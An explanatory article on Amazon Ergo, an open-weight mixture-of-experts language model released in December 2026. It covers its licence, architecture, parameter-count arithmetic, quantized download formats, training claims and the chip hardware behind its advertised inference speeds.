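# Amazon Ergo, the open-weight AI model released in December 2026

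## What Amazon released and the basic terms

Amazon Ergo is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Amazon released it on 1 December 2026 for writing software and for long business tasks that run with little supervision. Ergo is open-weight, so anyone who accepts its licence may download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own computers. Amazon also sells access to Ergo as a cloud service. Amazon's cloud already carried more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo is the first that the company built from scratch, according to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*.

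Amazon released Ergo at re:Invent, the yearly conference of its cloud-computing subsidiary, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The conference opened in Las Vegas on 30 November, according to クラウド Watch's *AWSの「re:Invent 2026」が開幕* (2026). Peter DeSantis, the Amazon senior vice-president responsible for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, introduced Ergo the next day during the chief executive's keynote (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) paraphrases him as betting that nobody in the room had woken up expecting to take home a new set of model weights. DeSantis placed Ergo slightly behind the newest models that companies keep private and ahead of the best models of a few months earlier.

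Amazon released the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, under the account of Frontier Model Research (FMR), the Amazon team that built Ergo. It released the paid version on Amazon Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models from Amazon and other companies. Customers can also use Ergo in Kiro, Amazon's AI-assisted programming environment, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Amazon also supplied ready-made packages for running the downloaded weights with vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open-weight models. The download is free, and Bedrock customers pay $1 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $3 per million output tokens.

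In the launch announcement, Amazon (2026) describes Ergo as "an agentic reasoning model built for real-world work". A reasoning model produces intermediate working before its final answer, and "agentic" refers to tasks that take many steps. Amazon's examples are mostly office tasks, such as turning an engineer's design document into a working software feature, checking documents against a policy for a legal team, and finding errors in a data set for an analyst. Amazon also says researchers and teachers can use Ergo to turn an idea into an interactive demonstration.

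The main facts about the model are these:

- 1.1 trillion parameters in total
- 55 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token
- text only, for both input and output
- a context of about one million tokens
- up to 128,000 tokens of output

### Parameters, tokens and inference

A parameter, or weight, is one of the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A language model converts text into lists of numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. For example, a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its parameters.

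Training sets these values automatically. A developer typically starts with random ones, runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct next token more probable. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The values stay fixed once training ends, and Amazon posted the finished set for download.

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only 5 per cent of them on each token, because each token passes through a few of many parallel sub-networks. The Hugging Face page lists 598 billion parameters, but that figure comes from the site's automatic description and is not the model's size.

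A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Four tokens are roughly three English words, though the ratio varies between models and is different for computer code. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A long answer takes many passes through the model, which is why companies quote speed in tokens per second and prices in dollars per million tokens.

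Ergo's context, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, is exactly 1,048,576 (2²⁰), according to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in an online software directory. By the rule of thumb for English, that is close to 800,000 words. The output limit of 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel. On a business task the context fills up faster than these figures suggest, because it holds the instructions, every file the model has opened, the results of every program it has run and everything it has produced.

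Ergo accepts only text, which limits its use for some of the office work that Amazon has in mind. It does not accept images, screenshots or diagrams, according to TrustList. Amazon lists the model under "Text Generation" on Hugging Face. A customer who wants Ergo to check a scanned contract must first use a separate program to convert the scan to text.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which happens every time someone uses it. Inference leaves the model's parameters unchanged. After release, they change only if someone trains the model further. Ergo can use a correction that a user typed earlier in the same session because the correction is still in the context, but a new session starts with the same parameters as before. Inference speed matters more for long tasks than for single questions. Gillin points out that a system working on its own may generate large amounts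 of text and code over many steps, so any delay per token adds up.

### From a prompt to a working chess game

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to open a file or run code, a surrounding program does so and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or the run reaches a limit the operator has set. The person states the goal once, at the start, instead of reading each answer and typing the next instruction as they would with an ordinary chatbot.

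Amazon illustrates this with a chess game, one of seven demonstrations in the announcement. Others include a picture of starlight bending around a black hole and the sorting of a weekend's customer-support email. The chess task began with a 31-word prompt for a self-contained web page on which a person could play a full game against the computer, with every rule correct. The prompt listed the rules that programmers tend to get wrong, such as castling, en passant and promotion. Amazon reports that no human gave any input after the prompt.

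An agent generally starts a job like this by breaking down the request. A chess program needs a way to record the position, a function that lists the legal moves, another that recognises the end of the game, an opponent that chooses a reply, and a board on the screen. The model writes code for these parts, and the surrounding program runs it. Error messages and wrong results come back as text, the model corrects the code, and the run ends when the checks succeed. Ergo cannot take in screenshots, so it cannot see the board it has drawn and can check the page only through text, such as the code itself and test output.

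Amazon says the finished page is a playable chess game that highlights legal moves and handles castling, en passant and promotion. It detects check, checkmate, stalemate, and draws by repetition, the fifty-move rule or insufficient material. It also has a scoresheet and a computer opponent with several difficulty levels. The prompt specified an opponent and correct rules, but not the scoresheet, the highlighting or the choice of levels.

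The program's move generation exactly matches the standard "perft" counts, which Amazon offers as one piece of hard evidence that the rules are right. Perft, short for performance test, is a routine check in which a chess program plays out every legal sequence of moves from a fixed position to a given depth and counts the sequences. From the normal starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves (one by each side), 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four. Programmers agreed on the correct totals long ago, so a program that overlooks a legal move or allows an illegal one will usually get the wrong total. Castling takes too long to arise from the starting position, so programmers also run the count from prepared positions in which the special moves are available at once.

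An exact match is good evidence that the pieces move correctly, including in the awkward cases. It doesn't test how strong the computer opponent is or whether the page is pleasant to use. A perft count also doesn't cover draws by repetition or by the fifty-move rule, because those depend on the history of the game.

Amazon chose the example, and companies choose demonstrations that came out well. The chess page is evidence that Ergo can complete a task of this kind from one short instruction, but it doesn't show how often Ergo would succeed at such tasks. Chess also has advantages that a task like checking a company's contracts against its internal policy lacks. Its rules are complete and unambiguous, there is a public test for the hardest part, and programmers have published many chess programs, some of which are probably in the training text of any large coding model.

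### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is available only through its maker's or a partner's service. The customer sends text to the service and receives text back, while the weights stay on the computers of the companies that run it. OpenAI's main GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and Amazon sells access to both on its cloud alongside Ergo. The maker can change a closed model, raise its price or withdraw it, and customers have to adapt.

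Anyone may download and run an open-weight model's weights under a licence, though the training data and code may stay private. A company can run the model on its own machines without sending documents to an outside service, and it can keep its copy whatever the maker does later. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples to adjust its parameters for a particular kind of work. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Ergo is ready for coding as released, but that businesses can train it for other long tasks. Amazon says customers want open weights for this sort of control. It released Ergo under its own licence, *LICENSE.md*, and users must also follow an acceptable-use policy.

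Open source is a stricter standard than open weight. Anyone who has an ordinary program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, can see how the program works and change it, but a file of 1.1 trillion numbers does not show how a model works in this way. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires the parameters, the code that trained and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People must also be free to use the system for any purpose. Someone who has only the weights can run a model and adjust it, but cannot rebuild it or find out exactly which texts it was trained on.

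Press coverage of Ergo has not always distinguished open weights from open source. 金 calls it an open-source model in the headline. In *AWS*, a Hungarian report on the conference, Koi (2026) notes that the two are not the same, and adds that the open-weight approach is typical of Chinese technology companies and sets Ergo apart from the products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

For comparison, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of language models, uses the term "open source" in its title and describes in some detail how the team trained the models. The team first trained for long contexts and tool use, then trained separate expert models for different domains, and then tested for weaknesses and trained further to fix them. The report gives other developers a description of the method, which they would not get from the weights alone, although the Open Source Initiative's definition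 would also require the code and information about the data.

For most business customers, being able to choose who runs the model may matter more than being able to rebuild it. On 3 December, two days after the release, the price-comparison page *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) already listed nine providers of Ergo, including Amazon Bedrock. Their services differed, and Featherless, for instance, offered a context of 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Bedrock offered.

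## The model's architecture and its true size

Ergo is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Each token passes through a stack of layers in order, and each layer has two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the word "it" in a question about a contract can pick up the meaning "the contract". The feed-forward stage then processes each token separately. In each layer of an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the same large feed-forward network. Ergo uses a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces that network with many small ones.

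TrustList, citing Amazon's model card, says Ergo has 256 of these small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token. Such counts are usually given per layer, so each layer would have its own set of experts.

Each expert is a small network, typically three tables of parameters. The division of labour between experts emerges during training, and nobody assigns an expert a subject such as law or chess. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the page for a Chinese model of about Ergo's size, shows how small an expert can be. That model represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers, and each expert works with 2,048 intermediate values. Three tables of 6,144 × 2,048 hold about 38 million parameters. The model has 384 experts in each of 69 layers, and together they hold about 1 trillion of its 1.02 trillion parameters.

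### One token's path through a layer

Take the token "king" in a request for a chess program. When it reaches the feed-forward stage, attention has already combined it with the surrounding text, and it is a list of several thousand numbers, x. A component called the router has one row of parameters, rᵢ, for each of the 256 experts. It multiplies x by each row, number by number, and adds up the products to give each expert a score:

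sᵢ = rᵢ · x, for i = 1, …, 256

The eight experts with the highest scores form the set T. The other 248 do nothing for this token. The router then converts the eight scores into shares that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the eight experts in T

If there were only two chosen experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their shares would be 0.73 and 0.27. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x, as does the shared expert S, and the layer combines the results:

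y = S(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where i runs over the same eight

The layer adds y to x and passes the sum to the next layer, where a separate router selects from a separate set of experts.

This is the common form of the calculation, but some models use a different function to turn scores into shares or multiply the experts' combined output by a constant. The code that runs Ergo's weights has to specify which variant the model uses, so anyone who downloads it can look it up.

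There are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256, and each token goes through a selection like this in layer after layer. In principle this allows very fine specialisation, but developers have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts during training, which would leave the rest to learn little. They usually do this by penalising uneven use or slightly raising the scores of underused experts. The shared expert also helps because it can do the processing that every token needs, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

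### Active and total parameters

Eight out of 256 is about 3 per cent, but Ergo's 55 billion active parameters are 5 per cent of its total. The difference comes from the parts that process every token, which include attention and the shared expert. Let A be the number of parameters in those parts and E the number in the routed experts, both in billions. A token uses all of A and one thirty-second of E:

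A + E = 1,100

A + E/32 = 55

The solution is E ≈ 1,079 and A ≈ 21. On this estimate, about 34 billion of the active parameters belong to the chosen experts and 21 billion to everything else. The estimate assumes that every layer with experts uses the same eight-in-256 pattern and that Amazon's count of active parameters includes all the other parts.

The active parameters determine the amount of computation per token. Each is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 110 billion operations. A dense model with 1.1 trillion parameters would need 2.2 trillion, 20 times as many. Attention adds to both figures, and it adds more as the context grows.

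Ergo does about as much computation per token as a 55-billion-parameter model, but it still needs a large server because a fast service keeps all 1.1 trillion parameters in the chips' memory. The software can't fetch the experts a token needs until the router has scored them, and the next token will probably need others. Fetching them from a disk each time would take far longer than the calculation itself. A busy service also uses nearly all the experts at once, because it processes tokens from many customers together. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96 per cent of the experts in each layer. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, reports that the official guides to running Ergo start at eight of Nvidia's B200 or H200 chips.

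Nvidia says its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, like Ergo, but only 550 billion in total. The two models therefore do about the same arithmetic on each token outside attention, but Ergo needs about twice the memory at the same numerical precision. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is closer to Ergo in the share of its parameters that are active, with 42 billion out of 1.02 trillion, or 4 per cent.

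Developers accept the extra memory use because adding experts lets a model store more of what it learns, with little extra computation per token. The comparison with Nemotron 3 Ultra can't show how much Amazon gained this way, because the two models also differ in layer design and training methods.

### Why Hugging Face shows 598 billion

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the figure in the headline of TechPowerUp's *Amazon Announces Ergo, a 1.1 Trillion Parameter Open Model*, which reprints Amazon's press release. The automatic description on Ergo's Hugging Face page incorrectly lists 598 billion, which would make the model seem about the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

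The explanation seems to lie in how the download stores its weights. The page has the tag "mxfp4", a format that stores each weight in 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which in MXFP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights in a language model are small fractions, so each block of 32 weights shares a scale, a power of two that multiplies them all. Suppose a block's scale is 1/64 and one of its weights is 0.04. Dividing by the scale gives 2.56, which rounds to 3, the nearest available value, so the model computes with 3/64, or about 0.047.

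The scale takes 8 bits, so a block of 32 weights needs 16 bytes for the weights and one for the scale. The total is 17 bytes, or 4.25 bits per weight.

Computers handle data in whole bytes, so Ergo's files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte. Each file is in the Safetensors format and begins with a list of its tables of numbers and their dimensions. A program that adds up the entries on that list will count each packed byte as one number, even though it contains two weights. Hugging Face appears to count this way. Its page tags Ergo as both "8-bit precision" and "mxfp4", which would make sense if the site registers the packed bytes as 8-bit numbers.

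Better support comes from Ergo's own numbers. TrustList gives the size of the MXFP4 download as 626 GB, where 1 GB is a billion bytes. Some parts of a compressed model usually stay in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per weight. Let Q be the number of weights in MXFP4 and R the number in 16 bits, both in billions. A block of 32 MXFP4 weights contributes 17 stored elements and 17 bytes. A 16-bit weight contributes one element and two bytes. This gives two equations:

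Stored elements: (17/32)Q + R = 598

Bytes: (17/32)Q + 2R = 626

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives R = 28. Then (17/32)Q = 570, so Q is about 1,073 and the total is about 1,101 billion parameters. The 598 billion elements would consist of 536.5 billion bytes holding two weights each, 33.5 billion scales and 28 billion ordinary 16-bit numbers.

This total is calculated from file sizes and is not a figure from Amazon. Both inputs are rounded to the nearest billion, so the total could be anywhere from 1,099 to 1,103 billion. The whole range rounds to the announced 1.1 trillion, which was not an input to the calculation.

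### The three downloads

Amazon also offers the weights in two larger formats, MXFP8 and BF16. MXFP8 still gives each block of 32 weights a shared scale but uses 8 bits for each weight, so rounding errors are smaller. BF16 uses 16 bits for every weight and has no shared scales. The split of 1,073 billion and 28 billion weights gives a predicted size for both files, assuming the same 28 billion weights stay in 16 bits in each.

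| Format | Bits per compressed weight, with scale | Size from the calculation | Size according to TrustList |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 626 GB (an input) | 626 GB |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 1.16 TB | 1.17 TB |
| BF16 | 16 (no compression) | 2.20 TB | 2.22 TB |

Both predictions are low by less than 1 per cent. Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap for the BF16 file, whose size alone would imply about 1,110 billion parameters. Both gaps would close if the two larger files contained about 9 billion parameters that the MXFP4 file lacks, but the file sizes aren't enough to confirm this explanation. The true size can't be 598 billion parameters, because the BF16 file would then be about 1.2 TB.

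The result also supports TrustList's count of eight active experts out of 256. The active-parameter calculation gives about 1,079 billion parameters for the routed experts, and the file sizes give about 1,073 billion for the compressed part. The two figures should be close if Amazon compressed the experts and little else. If 16 experts were active instead of eight, they alone would have about 67 billion parameters, more than the model's whole active total.

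The two methods agree less closely on the remaining parts, which come to 21 billion parameters by the first and 28 billion by the second. The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers may account for part of the difference, because the model looks up only one row of it per token and some developers leave it out of the active count.

Compressing only the experts is an established practice. The Hugging Face page *Ornith 1.5 397B MXFP4*, which describes another developer's conversion of a different model, states that only the routed experts use MXFP4 and the more sensitive parts are unchanged. The conversion reduced that model from about 790 GB to 239 GB. By the same arithmetic, about 95 per cent of its weights are in 4-bit form, compared with 97 per cent for Ergo. The experts are a good target because they take up nearly all the space and because an error in an expert affects only the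 tokens that pass through it, while an error in attention affects every token.

Rounding a weight from 16 bits to 4 changes the model's calculations and, according to the Ornith page, can cause small differences in output. Ornith's developer had checked that the files were sound but had not yet compared the quality of the answers with the original's. Customers using Ergo may likewise not have the most precise version. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* lists MXFP4 as the format at InferenceNet and Featherless, two of the outside companies that host Ergo, and gives no format for Amazon Bedrock. Two services selling Ergo can therefore return slightly different answers to the same prompt.

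### Attention and the million-token context

The experts account for nearly all of Ergo's size, but attention determines how well a model handles a long context. Standard attention compares each token with every token before it. For n tokens, it makes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the text quadruples the work. At Ergo's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, that is about 550 billion comparisons, which the model repeats many times in each layer.

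Memory is the second difficulty. To avoid recalculating everything at each step, the software stores some numbers for every earlier token in every layer. According to Xiaomi's specifications, each layer of MiMo-V2.5-Pro stores 2,560 numbers per token, or 5,120 bytes at 16 bits each. If all 70 layers kept these numbers for a million-token context, a single conversation would need about 376 GB of memory, more than half the size of Ergo's MXFP4 file.

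Xiaomi avoids this by using full attention in only 10 of the 70 layers. The other 60 use sliding-window attention, in which a token can draw only on a limited stretch of recent text. That reduces the stored numbers to about 54 GB plus a small amount for the windows. Information from further back still reaches a token through the 10 full-attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead combines attention with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size rather than separate numbers for every token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

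The context length Amazon gives for Ergo doesn't indicate which approach the model takes, because standard attention, sliding windows and Mamba layers can all reach a million tokens with enough hardware. Unlike training data, which can be kept secret, these details have to come with the model, because software can't run the weights without knowing the type and dimensions of each layer.

A context limit is also a poor guide to how well a model uses what is in the context. Xiaomi tested two of its models on tracing links through a large network described in text. One task was to follow links outward from a starting point, and the other was to find which points link to a given one. The older model, V2 Pro, declined rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens and scored zero on both tasks at a million. The newer V2.5 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.92 respectively at 512,000 tokens, but lost about a third of each score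 at a million, falling to 0.37 and 0.62.

An agent that has worked on a codebase for hours depends on this ability, because the file it needs may be several hundred thousand tokens back. Customers planning such work would learn more from testing the model at the context length they intend to use than from the advertised maximum.

### How Amazon trained Ergo

Anyone who downloads Ergo can inspect its architecture, but outsiders rely on Amazon's disclosures to learn how it was trained. The fullest account is in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026). Amazon says it built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months. It pretrained Ergo on large clusters of GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia is best known for, and did part of the post-training on Trainium, its own line of AI chips.

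Pretraining, the long first phase of next-token prediction, produces a base model, which can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent.

Amazon also estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient on code, and 5.9 times on documents, as Kimi K2 Base, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Compute efficiency usually refers to how much training computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If Amazon uses the term this way, its method needs about 5 per cent as much computation as Moonshot's to do equally well on code, and about 17 per cent as much on documents.

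Such ratios depend heavily on how a company estimates them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Base once, with one amount of computation, so what the same method would achieve with more or less has to be extrapolated. A small change in the assumed curve can change the ratio a great deal. The ratio also depends on the test, with a threefold difference between code and documents. Kimi K2 Base is also old by the standards of the field, and Amazon used Moonshot's much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as the baseline for its claims about speed and cost. The efficiency figures are evidence that Amazon's methods improved on those of 2025, but not that Amazon is ahead of its current competitors.

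They also don't give the total amount of computation. A common rule of thumb puts this at six operations per active parameter per training token, two for running the model and four for working out how to adjust it. FriendliAI (2026), a hosting company that reproduces Nvidia's documentation, gives about 20 trillion training tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra. That model has 55 billion active parameters, so training it would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ergo has the same number of active parameters, so each trillion tokens of its pretraining would have taken about 3.3 × 10²³ operations. Paul gives no token count for Ergo, so its total can't be calculated this way.

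Post-training for a model like Ergo normally includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For a coding task, the grade can be as simple as whether the code passes its tests. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, so a company can do it on chips designed for fast output.

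Paul's account doesn't cover the tasks, the grading or how much of the post-training used Trainium. Nvidia says it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra using worked examples, reinforcement learning, and a form of distillation in which several teacher models guide the new model's own attempts. It also says it pretrained the model in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. Another developer could learn from these details which methods to try, but they are far from a complete recipe.

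Amazon tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses and says it kept the data for those tasks out of training. This is the only specific statement Amazon makes about the training data. The exclusion matters because a model can score well on a test by having seen the answers. Outsiders can't check the statement from the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a full list of training documents from them. The Hugging Face page lists English as Ergo's language, which suggests Amazon expects the model to work best in English but doesn't show what share of the training text was in English.

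## How Amazon's chips reach 400 to 2,200 tokens per second

Amazon says Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on the standard Bedrock service, which uses Amazon's Trainium3 chip. It says a faster service called Turbo produces up to 2,200 using Trainium3SR, a system that adds a second kind of chip. Both speeds depend largely on how quickly the hardware can move the model's weights to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

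### Reading the prompt and writing the output

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, including any attached files, and stores the numbers that attention will need later. All these tokens are available from the start, so a chip can load a table of weights once and apply it to thousands of them. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer, normally with one pass for each token, as the blog of the serving software vLLM (2026) explains.

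Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, describes prefill as heavy on computation and decode as heavy on traffic between memory and processor. The specifications of Trainium3 show how large the difference is. AWS gives each chip 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The chip can read this memory at up to 4.9 TB per second and perform up to 2.52 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. (The AWS page prints the second figure in teraflops, or trillions, but that must be a misprint, because it would make Trainium3 hundreds of times slower than its predecessor.)

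Ergo's smallest download is 626 GB, which fits in the memory of five such chips. Excluding attention, processing a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, which the five chips would complete in 0.9 seconds at their maximum rate. Reading every weight once would take them only 0.03 seconds. Even if the software split the prompt into ten parts and reread all the weights for each, arithmetic would still take most of the time.

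In decode, by contrast, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. One output token takes 110 billion operations, or about 9 microseconds of arithmetic on the same five chips, but reading the active weights takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, more than 100 times as long. The chips have to read weights again for the next token because their internal workspace is far too small to hold them and the router will probably select other experts. Faster memory would therefore speed up a single conversation a great deal, while faster arithmetic would have almost no effect.

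### The memory bandwidth behind 400 tokens per second

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. For one conversation, the bandwidth needed is the data read per token multiplied by the tokens per second. If all 55 billion active weights were in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each, generating one token would require reading about 29 GB. At 400 tokens per second, that is about 12 TB per second, which would take at least three Trainium3 chips.

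The true figure is probably higher, because Ergo's download appears to keep nearly everything except the experts at 16 bits, and that part makes up about 21 billion of the active weights. With only the experts in a compressed format, the reads per token at least double:

| How the active weights are stored | Read per token | Bandwidth at 400 tokens/s | Bandwidth at 2,200 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
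| All in MXFP4 | 29 GB | 12 TB/s | 64 TB/s |
| Experts in MXFP4, the rest in 16 bits | 60 GB | 24 TB/s | 132 TB/s |
| Experts in MXFP8, the rest in 16 bits | 77 GB | 31 TB/s | 170 TB/s |
| All in 16 bits | 110 GB | 44 TB/s | 242 TB/s |

The second row corresponds to the 626 GB download. At 24 TB per second, one conversation would use nearly all the bandwidth of five Trainium3 chips, which is also the number of chips needed to store the file.

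Attention also requires reading the numbers stored for earlier tokens. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Ergo has three sliding-window attention layers for every layer with full attention. It also uses grouped-query attention, in which several parallel attention calculations share one set of stored numbers. Both choices reduce the amount of data read. For example, if Ergo had 70 layers and stored 5,120 bytes per token in each, like Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, its full-attention layers would add about 9 GB of reads per output token at a context of 100,000 tokens, and about 90 GB at a million. An agent could therefore run much more slowly near the end of a long session than at the start.

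### Batching and drafting

When a service batches tokens from many customers, it reads a weight once and uses it for several tokens. A batch of 100 tokens uses nearly all of Ergo's experts, so with the experts in MXFP4, one pass would read about 590 GB and produce 100 tokens. That is about 6 GB per token, a tenth of the amount read per token when serving a single conversation.

But every customer in the batch has to wait for the larger read. To give all 100 of them 400 tokens per second, the service would need about 236 TB per second. A server of linked chips can supply that. A full Trainium3 UltraServer, with 144 chips, has up to 20.7 TB of memory and 706 TB per second of total bandwidth, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). A company serving a model can choose large batches, which make each token cheaper, or small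 ones, which make each customer's output faster, so a single speed figure applies only to a particular batch size.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. A small, fast component drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. vLLM says the method preserves the main model's output behaviour, because no token enters the answer without passing the check. In its tests on AMD chips, the gain varied with the drafting method, the model and the kind of text. Drafting usually works better on predictable text, such as routine code, than on unusual prose.

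Drafting reduces memory reads less in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. Suppose a model checked four positions in each pass and produced three new tokens on average. In a dense model, the reads per token would fall by two-thirds. In Ergo, if the experts for each position were selected independently, four positions would use nearly four times as many experts as one. The pass would read about 110 GB, or 37 GB per token, which is about 40 per cent less than the 60 GB read without drafting. Neighbouring tokens may well share some experts, which would increase the saving.

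These methods make it impossible to work out from 400 tokens per second how many chips Amazon uses. Delay also limits speed, even with these methods. An UltraServer that devoted all its bandwidth to one conversation could in theory read 60 GB nearly 12,000 times a second, far more often than either of Amazon's speeds requires. But the layers run in order, and the chips that share a layer must exchange results before the next one can start. Without drafting, 2,200 tokens per second allows 0.45 milliseconds per pass, which would be 6.5 microseconds per layer in a 70-layer model. Small fixed delays in reaching memory and other chips take up much of that time, which must also cover reading, calculating and exchanging results.

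### What the second chip does

Trainium3SR pairs Trainium3 with a chip built around static random-access memory (SRAM). HBM holds a lot of data but is on separate silicon from the processor. SRAM is on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits, so data travels a shorter distance and arrives sooner.

Trainium3 already has some SRAM, but uses it only as a workspace. Each core has 32 MB, according to Tom's Hardware, and Ergo's smallest download is about 20,000 times as large, so the weights stream through the SRAM from HBM. Trainium3 handles prefill, which benefits from its arithmetic capacity, and the new SRAM chip takes over for decode, where fast memory access matters more.

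After the prefill, the second chip needs access to the numbers that attention stored for the prompt. In the 70-layer illustration, these take up about 9 GB for a 100,000-token prompt. Trainium3 chips exchange data at 2.56 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware. If the connection to the SRAM chip is as fast, the transfer would take about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate a long answer.

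The drawback of SRAM is its size. Storing one bit typically takes six transistors, so Ergo's 626 GB would take about 30 trillion. Nvidia's B200, one of the largest AI chips, has 208 billion, so keeping all of Ergo in SRAM would require many chips. Leaving some of the data in HBM, such as the stored numbers for long contexts, would reduce that number. Dotson mentions the SRAM chip sending data back during decode, which is consistent with this arrangement but doesn't establish it.

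Amazon also says the pairing uses power more efficiently, as Mzekandaba reports. This is plausible because moving data between chips takes much more energy than moving it within one. AWS is more specific about Trainium3 without the second chip, which it says produces more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, with about the same wait for each user.

Press reports use the name Trainium3SR in two ways. Dotson uses it for the whole system, and Xie and colleagues also call it a system, while Millward describes it as a chip that Amazon pairs with Trainium3. All three are describing the same hardware.

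### Designing the model and the chip together

According to Mzekandaba, Amazon describes Ergo as "co-designed and built using Trainium3SR". In co-design, a model's developers choose its structure to suit the chip's strengths and limits, and the chip's designers plan for the calculations the model will need. For example, a team can choose the dimensions of each expert so that its tables divide evenly among the chip's cores, or use a number format that the chip handles well.

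One feature of Ergo looks like a choice of this kind. Most open-weight models use the three-table expert design, called SwiGLU. Ergo's experts use a simpler function, ReLU², and Xie and colleagues say its benefits are mostly in speed. It needs only two tables. The first turns the token's numbers into a longer list of intermediate values. The function then replaces every negative value with zero and squares the rest:

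f(x) = max(0, x)²

The values −2, 0.5 and 3, for example, become 0, 0.25 and 9. The second table turns the result back into a list of the original length. A zero contributes nothing, so the software can skip the part of the second table that would multiply it. If half the values were zero, the software could skip a quarter of the expert's weights, and in principle the chip would not need to read them either. The function is also simple enough for software to combine it with the steps around it, which avoids sending intermediate results to memory and back.

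Xie and colleagues otherwise call the architecture "very conservative" and find no innovation in it more recent than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Sliding windows and grouped-query attention reduce memory traffic on any company's chips, so they are weak evidence that Amazon designed the model for Trainium in particular.

Although Amazon co-designed Ergo with its own chips, it pretrained the model on GPUs, and customers can run the download on Nvidia's chips. Millward reports that Peter DeSantis said in the keynote that Amazon would also optimise other models for Trainium3SR, including those of its partners. Amazon has a commercial interest in showing what its chips can do. In its public descriptions, it doesn't separate the hardware's contribution to Ergo's speed from that of the model's design.

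### What the speeds mean for a long task

Ergo's maximum output of 128,000 tokens takes 5 minutes 20 seconds at 400 tokens per second and 58 seconds at 2,200. A person chatting with the model would notice little difference, because 400 tokens is about 300 words, more than anyone can read in a second. The higher speed is useful mainly when a person or another program is waiting for a finished result, and for reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens as they work through a problem.

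An agent gains less than the ratio of 5.5 suggests, because it does more than produce text. It also runs tests, searches files, installs software and waits for other services to respond. These steps mostly run on ordinary processors, and a faster model doesn't shorten them. The agent often can't continue in the meantime, since its next step depends on the result. The total time for a task is roughly

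T = N/v + P + W

where N is the number of output tokens, v the output speed, P the time spent on prefill and W the time spent waiting for tools.

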